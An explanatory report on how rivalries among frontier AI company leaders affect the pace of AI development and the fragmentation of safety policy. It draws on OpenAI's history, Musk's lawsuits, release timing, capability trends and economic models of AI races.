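# Do divisions among frontier AI leaders slow progress or fragment AI safety policy?

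## Who leads frontier AI, and what divides them?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023 and has since merged it with the rocket company SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, which became known in AI for releasing open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Jensen Huang's position is slightly different because his company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips the industry uses to train its models, and so sells to several sides of their disputes.

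Some of these people were once colleagues at OpenAI, which Altman and Musk co-founded and where Amodei directed research. They now compete for customers and investors and criticise one another in public, and Musk has also gone to court. Their quarrels matter because the same few people influence both how fast AI advances and what happens to safety policy (the laws, standards and company rules that aim to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm).

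### How one laboratory became three rivals

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and OpenAI's founders did not want one company to control the most powerful AI. They set up OpenAI as a competitor and saw this as a way to make AI safer. The new laboratory would develop the technology for the benefit of humanity, without having to earn a return for shareholders.

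Musk was OpenAI's main early funder. In early 2018 he proposed to take control of it, either by taking a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused. Musk left the board that February, publicly citing a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work.

By then a different argument, about governments, had already soured relations inside the laboratory, though accounts of it conflict. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, trace it to the autumn of 2017, when an adviser Amodei had hired gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could coordinate among AI companies, and later between them and the US government, to work towards some kind of international regime for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, saw a way to raise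 money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

In The New Yorker's version, relayed by PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI would play the powers off against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the scheme as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party acts in its own interest and the result is worse for all of them. Clark is not a neutral witness, since he left with Amodei and now works at Anthropic, but The New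 Yorker also reviewed documents from the time and concluded that the plan was real.

Kevin Roose of The Atlantic interviewed more than 150 people about the rift, and five of them described what insiders called the "Countries Plan". According to 龙's summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI out of private hands for national security reasons, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and spend the money on development. Another summary of Roose's article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), describes the original idea as a consortium of countries that would build AGI together, share the gains and manage the risks. It later became a contest in which countries would pay for priority access. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that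 the plan would feed an arms race and that OpenAI would lose its moral legitimacy.

OpenAI rejects this description. Its spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. OpenAI conceded to The New Yorker only that "ideas were batted around at a high level". The two sides may remember the same conversations, since a consortium whose members pay for early access can look like cooperation to its proponents and an auction to its critics. OpenAI shelved the idea once Microsoft invested.

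Amodei stayed for three more years, and much of the conflict in that time had little to do with governments or safety. According to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did the job badly. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT language models. Amodei was angry at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. At a meeting in 2020, Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

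Roose's reporting puts more weight on safety. Amodei asked Altman which outside customers had permission to test GPT-3, received a list, and later found a longer list. During talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, he wanted a guarantee that Microsoft could not obstruct OpenAI's charter promise to help a safer rival, and he came to believe that Altman had misled him about it. Altman does not recall the dispute, according to 量子位. Some colleagues thought Amodei tied his own opinions to safety so consistently that anyone who disagreed looked careless, and managers suspected him of using the word to win control over decisions.

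The accounts also differ on what ended the negotiations. The Wall Street Journal reports that Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Roose reports that Amodei wanted his safety team to be able to veto new products. The two accounts are compatible, and the veto demand concerned power as well as safety. OpenAI refused. In December 2020 Amodei and six colleagues told an all-staff video meeting that they were leaving, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. According to 龙, the separation agreement gave them a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, barred them from poaching for a year after that, and prohibited both sides from disparaging each other in public.

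Before he left OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies, which he thought included OpenAI, expect to improve the world by building and selling products. "Public-good" companies do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic's founders pictured a laboratory of about 50 people. It now employs thousands and sells products that compete directly with OpenAI's, so the split did not produce one market company and one public-good company.

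### Musk's lawsuits

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024 and moved the case to a federal court that August. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The co-founders answered that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS. Their lawyers added that his donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind in an expensive race (The Decoder, 2026). The restructuring argument may well be true, though it is a surprising one from a laboratory founded as the non-profit alternative to Google.

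On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once, saying, "There's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Fortune, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, and the judge had ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial. Musk dismissed the result as a technicality and announced an appeal.

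Two other cases are about business. In June 2026 a judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's claim over trade secrets because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal them, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the other case, an antitrust suit in Texas, Musk's companies allege that Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026. OpenAI then asked the court for the settlement terms, arguing that they might undermine the remaining claims against it, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

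### Personal, commercial and doctrinal division

At least three different things divide frontier AI leaders, and any one can be present without the others.

Personal division is distrust between leaders. Early in 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on terms that Anthropic had refused, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", as Fortune (2026) reported. Each man was questioning the other's honesty, and neither charge depends on a particular view of how to make a model safe.

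Commercial division is competition for money and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic's race to go public is a clear example, because their chief executives could have behaved the same way even if they trusted each other completely. Many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. The companies needed some of the same banks, so executives on both sides pressed their advisers for news of the other's plans, and some banks set up barriers between their teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

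Doctrinal division is disagreement about what makes AI safe. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI leaders bringing rival blueprints to Washington and clashing over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Those who favour spreading it worry mainly that a few companies or governments will hold all the power, while those who favour containment worry mainly about what careless or malicious people could do with the most capable models. The disagreement is older than Anthropic. In early 2016 Brockman, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy concerned with AI risk, argued about it in the San Francisco house that Amodei and Karnofsky shared. Brockman thought AI's makers had a duty to tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei thought they should tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as the speed of progress.

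Most quarrels among AI leaders mix doctrine, commercial rivalry and personal distrust, and the parties often disagree about the mixture. Musk presented his suit against OpenAI as a defence of its mission, which would make the dispute doctrinal. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla who knows both Musk and Altman, said in Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* that their relationship is so broken that Altman looks at what Musk does and decides to do the opposite. These causes call for different remedies. A law with outside inspection can bind people who distrust each other and stop a cautious company from losing business to a reckless one, but it cannot settle a disagreement about what the law should require.

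The leaders' quarrels also don't divide them into stable camps, and personal hostility is a poor guide to who wants which rules. Musk is suing OpenAI, yet xAI and OpenAI both signed agreements with the Pentagon when Anthropic lost its contract. Amodei has compared the court fight between Musk and Altman to one between Hitler and Stalin, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower AI development in September 2026. A headline in The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, suggests that the two companies are also working together on policy.

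### What it would mean to slow progress or fragment policy

"Progress" can refer to capability (what the models can do) or to safety (how well people can understand, test and control them). Division could easily help one and hurt the other. Race dynamics, the pressure to move faster or take more risk because a rival may arrive first, might speed up capability while leaving less time for safety work. Slower capability growth is not always bad, either. Advocates of pacing want to slow it deliberately so that safety work can keep up, and if the feuds did this, those advocates might see it as a benefit.

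"Fragmented policy" is an even looser term, and it could mean three things. The first is that companies follow different rules. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold. A model that triggers extra safeguards at one company might not do so at another. The second is conflicting lobbying, as when one company supports a state's AI law and another asks for federal pre-emption, a national law or order that would override it. The third is a lack of common standards, because no industry body has the authority to set shared tests and certify who passes them. Different company rules could be harmless, or even useful as a way to try out different approaches. Lobbying that leaves a serious danger with no law at all is harder to defend.

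The usual proposal for fixing fragmentation is coordination, in which companies follow a shared rule or plan, either by agreement or because a law requires it. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, so some proposals include an antitrust exemption, which would let companies cooperate where the law might otherwise forbid it. Coordination also risks regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and this would be easier if their leaders agreed about everything.

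## Has rivalry slowed AI development or sped it up?

Most documented cases suggest that rivalry has sped up AI development. Companies have brought launches forward because of a rival, and people who left one company after a quarrel have started another. Division also slows development by spreading chips and researchers across companies, but this effect is harder to see because nobody records the models a company did not train for lack of them. Much of the evidence concerns release dates, and a company can release a model three months early without having learned to build a better one.

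### What division costs

The simplest way rivalry slows development is by duplicating work. Suppose three companies each use 100 units of computing power to train models of roughly equal ability. Together they have used 300 units, but the best model in the world was trained on only 100. One organisation with the same chips could have trained a larger model, or used the other 200 units to test ideas that none of the three had room for. Rivalry also duplicates the work of researchers, who are scarce too. Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, according to a history of their rivalry in Inside Retail, and much of that time presumably went into work that its founders' former colleagues were also doing.

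Secrecy makes the duplication worse. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, one of its research heads said the company had improved pretraining, the first stage of building a model, but declined to describe the methods (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Google had announced its own pretraining improvements three weeks earlier. The two teams may have solved the same problem separately, but outsiders cannot tell.

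More recently, Anthropic showed internal evidence to METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If the redactions work, they slow Anthropic's rivals.

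But good ideas do not seem to stay with one company for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reasoning models out by late January 2025, and Anthropic had one by late February, according to release dates collected by the research group Epoch AI. Rivals could see that the method worked, and they needed four to six months to follow. If OpenAI had shared the method, rivals would have saved that effort, but the best model in the world would have improved sooner only if they had used the time to find something OpenAI had not.

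Quarrels take people away from research too. According to To Vima, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 to list every OpenAI employee and their important contributions, and 10% to 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs. One of them later co-founded Anthropic. By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to review one another in writing, and Daniela Amodei answered Brockman's criticisms point by point. At the end of that year, the research chief whose team had launched GPT-2 and GPT-3 left OpenAI. All this probably delayed OpenAI by some months, though it is hard to say how many.

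Lawsuits have had less effect. In the three and a half months before a jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, OpenAI released three models that each set a new record on Epoch AI's index of AI capability. Court cases mostly occupy executives and lawyers. They could slow a company by frightening investors, but three weeks after the verdict OpenAI announced its first step towards going public, at a valuation of around $1 trillion.

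### Launches that a rival brought forward

Reuters reported in June 2026 that the boom in generative AI might have come later if OpenAI and Anthropic had not been such intense rivals. The evidence, in the full text that Inside Retail reprinted, is mostly about a few weeks in late 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early that year and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI's managers considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

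The rumours brought the launch forward by about three and a half months compared with the March plan. OpenAI already had the models it needed, so the rumours did not improve the technology. The larger effect came after the launch, when ChatGPT drew millions of users and the big technology companies scrapped their product plans. A few months later, Anthropic launched Claude, which it had held back for about a year.

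The story depends on what four unnamed people remembered more than three years later, and Forbes published an earlier, different account. In February 2023 it reported, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on products for particular fields. Those products failed to catch on inside the company, while tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were changing the industry. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been especially taken with the chatbot. On this account, OpenAI had reasons to launch in November that did not involve Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, but the Forbes one makes the personal feud less important and general competition more important.

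In a 2025 case with clearer dates, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reports that OpenAI then moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December. The model came out on December 11. According to a Verge report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of a rival's announcement, development problems or a shortage of server capacity.

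Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, disputed part of this, telling reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week. Test customers had already had the model for several weeks, which, as Kahn points out, would mean that OpenAI had finished it before Altman declared the code red. So the pressure from Google could have moved the launch by about three weeks at most. It also slowed other work, because OpenAI delayed several projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT.

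Something similar happened, or nearly did, in September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that day. About two weeks later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum. Amodei had recently called on the whole industry to slow down. The plan was still under discussion, so the article shows what executives were considering but not that they changed a release date.

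Matching release dates alone are weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, but companies that release something every few weeks will sometimes do so on the same day by chance. Still, people in the industry expect the two companies' releases to come close together. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, the bet is that OpenAI will soon follow, "and vice versa".

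### New companies and more money

Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. The race involves more than launch dates, because the split also created a second company that could raise money, buy chips and choose what to work on. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI responded by moving more resources into its own, Codex. A year earlier, Amodei had redirected Anthropic researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

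Revenue links this competition to capability, because companies spend much of it on computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) totals the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

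The split did not cause all of that growth, since some of Anthropic's customers would have paid OpenAI if Anthropic had never existed. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts what is left after it has paid Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Competition also lowers prices, which leaves less money per customer for the next round of chips. Still, two companies with separate backers and products have probably attracted more money than OpenAI would have alone.

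### How fast is progress, and what can a trend show?

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, based on data up to September 1, 2026.

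Progress may have accelerated in fewer areas than those numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, and those three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

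METR tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR (2026) estimated that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The test is running out of tasks hard enough to measure models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

Both trends are fast, but this does not show that rivalry sped up development. OpenAI and Anthropic were rivals both in 2023, when the index was rising by 6 points a year, and in 2025, when it was rising by 14. The main change between those years was a set of new techniques. More recently, AI itself has become part of the explanation. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate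 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance, which a single combined laboratory could also have used, with about 80% of the current acceleration.

The list of record-holders has the same limitation. OpenAI built ten of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record on the index. Without Google's and Anthropic's models, the line hardly changes, and OpenAI alone still reaches 161.7 points in April 2026. The rivals may have contributed little to the frontier, or OpenAI may equally have moved as fast as it did because they were close behind. Deleting the rivals' scores doesn't remove any effect they had on OpenAI's pace.

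The year after GPT-4's release was the nearest thing to a period without close competition. No model beat it on the index from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, and five more records followed before the end of that year. This pattern could mean that the leader relaxed until a rival caught up, or that it needed a year to build its next generation of models. Claude 3 Opus also beat GPT-4 by only about a third of a point, well within the margin of error, so the evidence for a turning point is thin.

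### Would one project have been faster?

Some proposals would merge the West's leading AI companies into a single project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect the speed of development. The main argument that it would speed things up is that one organisation with all the companies' chips could do larger training runs and avoid duplicating research.

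Forethought says a merged American project might still be slower because it would probably be more bureaucratic, fewer separate projects could mean less innovation, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Competition also gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, so a single project might build more capable systems but release them later. Forethought considers the net effect on speed unclear, and leans against a merger because of the power such a project would hold.

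Whether rivalry slows AI development depends largely on what limits progress. If the main limit is chips, pooling them should help a lot. If it is ideas or good management, having several companies helps because one can make a bad decision without stopping the others. If the Forbes account is right, OpenAI had shelved the product that became ChatGPT only weeks before launching it, and a lone project that made the same choice would have had no competitor to make it reconsider. The growing use of AI in research may strengthen the case for pooling, since chips can then do some of the work that companies now compete to hire people to do.

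A merger would also work only if the researchers stayed. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in late 2023, its directors spoke with Amodei about combining the two companies under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive later testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". According to Inside Retail, the news infuriated many OpenAI employees, who stayed angry after Altman's return. Some would probably have left rather than work for Amodei, taking their knowledge to a rival or a new company.

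## What do economic models say about competition and safety?

Economists who model AI races mostly study how careful rival laboratories would be, rather than whether merging them would speed up or slow down progress. Their models can't predict what Altman or Amodei will do, but they are useful because their assumptions are explicit. A reader can check which assumption produces the danger and whether the danger would remain if the leaders trusted each other.

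Most of these models assume that safety work slows development, since a chip that is testing one model cannot be training the next. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes up. If safety work did not slow development, most of the conflict in the models would disappear.

### Enmity between teams

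Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model that includes a number for hostility. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the authors assume will be extremely powerful. The model has five main ingredients:

- The number of teams is n.
- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
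- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team chooses its own level.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 it does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information is what the teams know about their own and one another's capability.

A team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the highest score wins. If μ, the range of possible skill, is large, differences in skill matter far more than anything a team could gain by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 in a disaster.

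Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

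s = μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With five teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 leads each team to choose a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the probability is 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, every team takes full precautions and the probability is zero. The number of teams and their skill are the same in all three cases.

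The authors also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. For the same five teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
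|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, but it eliminates it only when the teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, as lagging players also did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A team that knows it is strong takes risks when it can see a rival close behind.

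In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how much a team would lose if another team succeeded, so it is not quite the opposite of friendliness, despite their slogan "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". Two chief executives could be close friends and still have high enmity if either company would go bankrupt when the other won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also interprets enmity commercially, suggesting that a firm may mind losing less if being first brings little advantage, or if a disaster would damage an economy it depends on. Convictions about who should win can also raise enmity. OpenAI's founders, for example, strongly preferred that Google not win, whatever they felt about its employees.

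Reconciliation would make this race safer only if it changed how much a company loses by not winning. Sharing profits or merging would do that, but an apology probably wouldn't. The result also assumes a single race with one winner. OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing after ChatGPT launched, and a company that expects to be selling products next year has less reason to risk everything to finish first.

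### More companies sharing the same resources

Competition can make AI more dangerous even among companies that are indifferent to one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. An earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), describes the mechanism. Each firm reaches AGI at a random time, which tends to be earlier if it puts more resources into speed. The chance of catastrophe depends on how the first firm to reach AGI divided its resources between speed and safety. A catastrophe hurts every firm, and if there is none, the first firm wins a prize.

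Adding a firm to this race has two opposing effects. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, so it has less reason to race. But a firm's recklessness matters only if that firm finishes first. Its chance of doing so falls from one in two with two equal firms to one in ten with ten, so each firm worries less about the danger it adds. On balance, total speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives both rise.

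An industry can speed up even as each firm in it slows down. Suppose a hypothetical industry has 100 units of resources to split between speed and safety. Two firms with 50 units each might spend 20 apiece on speed, or 40 in total. Five firms with 20 units each might spend 12 apiece, or 60 in total. With five firms, each spends less on speed, but the industry spends 20 units more on speed and 20 less on safety.

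The authors also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, reaching AGI changes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's own account of the research, that a firm "may as well participate" because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and keep building it.

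Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, more resources can make AGI safer because a firm can work on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with two or three companies.

The result about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources. That assumption does not fit the split at OpenAI very well, because Anthropic probably brought extra money into the industry. In the model, a larger budget for each firm makes AGI arrive even sooner, and whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms.

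In this model, goodwill between the firms' leaders would change little, because each firm wants to win and does not care which rival wins if it loses. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita add that countries may also race faster just to stop a rival from winning, a motive close to enmity that better relations could reduce. For companies, a credible commitment would do more than goodwill. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris.

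### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the reasons for racing and is less hopeful about one company slowing down alone. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for capability research. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

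A catastrophe at any one company destroys the future earnings of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so the companies face less danger at each level of capability. Gan asks how much danger an extra month must remove before a company will accept the delay. The relevant quantity is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. In the main calibration, the calculation goes as follows:

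1. A month's delay costs a company 0.25% because it receives its earnings later.
2. The delay also costs it 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The total cost is 2.75%.
3. A company that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by delaying together.
4. It therefore accepts the month only if a delay by all three would remove three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

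If a common rule makes all three companies slow down together, nobody's odds of winning change and the industry gets the whole safety benefit. The one-month delay is then worth accepting if it removes just 0.25%. Gan splits the 8.3% into 0.25 points for delayed earnings, 0.50 for the hazard externality (the danger that a company imposes on others and ignores) and 7.5 for the contest.

The differences in speed and danger are very large:

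| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
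| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

How much of the gap between racing and the common rule the contest explains depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first, because each force multiplies the other. Removing the contest first, as in the second row, closes 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest explains only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%.

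These percentages also depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

A more basic problem with the contest's share is that Gan never measures the contest directly. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, finds that late earnings and the externality can't explain that much research, and attributes the rest to the prize. If real companies hurry for some other reason, such as needing revenue or believing that catastrophe is unlikely, the method counts that as part of the contest. The numbers are best read as how large the contest would have to be if the model were right, and Gan also presents them as an illustrative scenario.

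The result about unilateral restraint depends less on that split. If one company cuts its research to 0.06%, the level the common rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals can even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. UChicago Harris's optimism about credible commitments therefore depends on how strongly competitors respond, and in Gan's model they respond weakly.

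A rule about safety spending alone also leaves the risk high. When every company has to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the companies race harder and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. This matters for agreements that require safety checks but don't limit the speed of development, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

Goodwill would help if companies counted their rivals' gains as partly their own. Gan does not make this calculation, but if each company valued a dollar of a rival's earnings at 50 cents, the formulas would lower the 8.3% threshold to about 2.3%. The probability of catastrophe would then be below 33%. Few shareholders would want their company run this way unless they also owned shares in the rival. A chief executive who got on better with competitors but still tried to maximise one company's value would not change the threshold.

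### Keeping a pause without trust

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and keep it. If companies can instead watch one another and respond, even enemies may be able to cooperate, as a simple hypothetical example shows.

Two companies decide in each period whether to pause or race. If both pause, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single period this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both will race because each earns more by racing whatever the other does.

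Now suppose that the periods continue indefinitely. Each company pauses until it catches the other racing, then races forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of earning 1 in the next period. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good as cheating if δ is 0.5 or more.

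If cheating stays hidden for two periods, the cheating company collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. For companies with a discount factor of 0.6, pausing is worth 7.5. Cheating is worth 6.5 if the rival notices after one period, so they pause, but 8.9 if it stays hidden for two periods, so they race.

The threat of retaliation can keep the companies cooperating even if they dislike each other. Goodwill could replace the threat if an executive would feel bad enough about cheating to give up the extra 2. The threat works only if the companies expect to keep competing. A company that thinks its next model will win the race permanently has little reason to fear what a rival will do afterwards.

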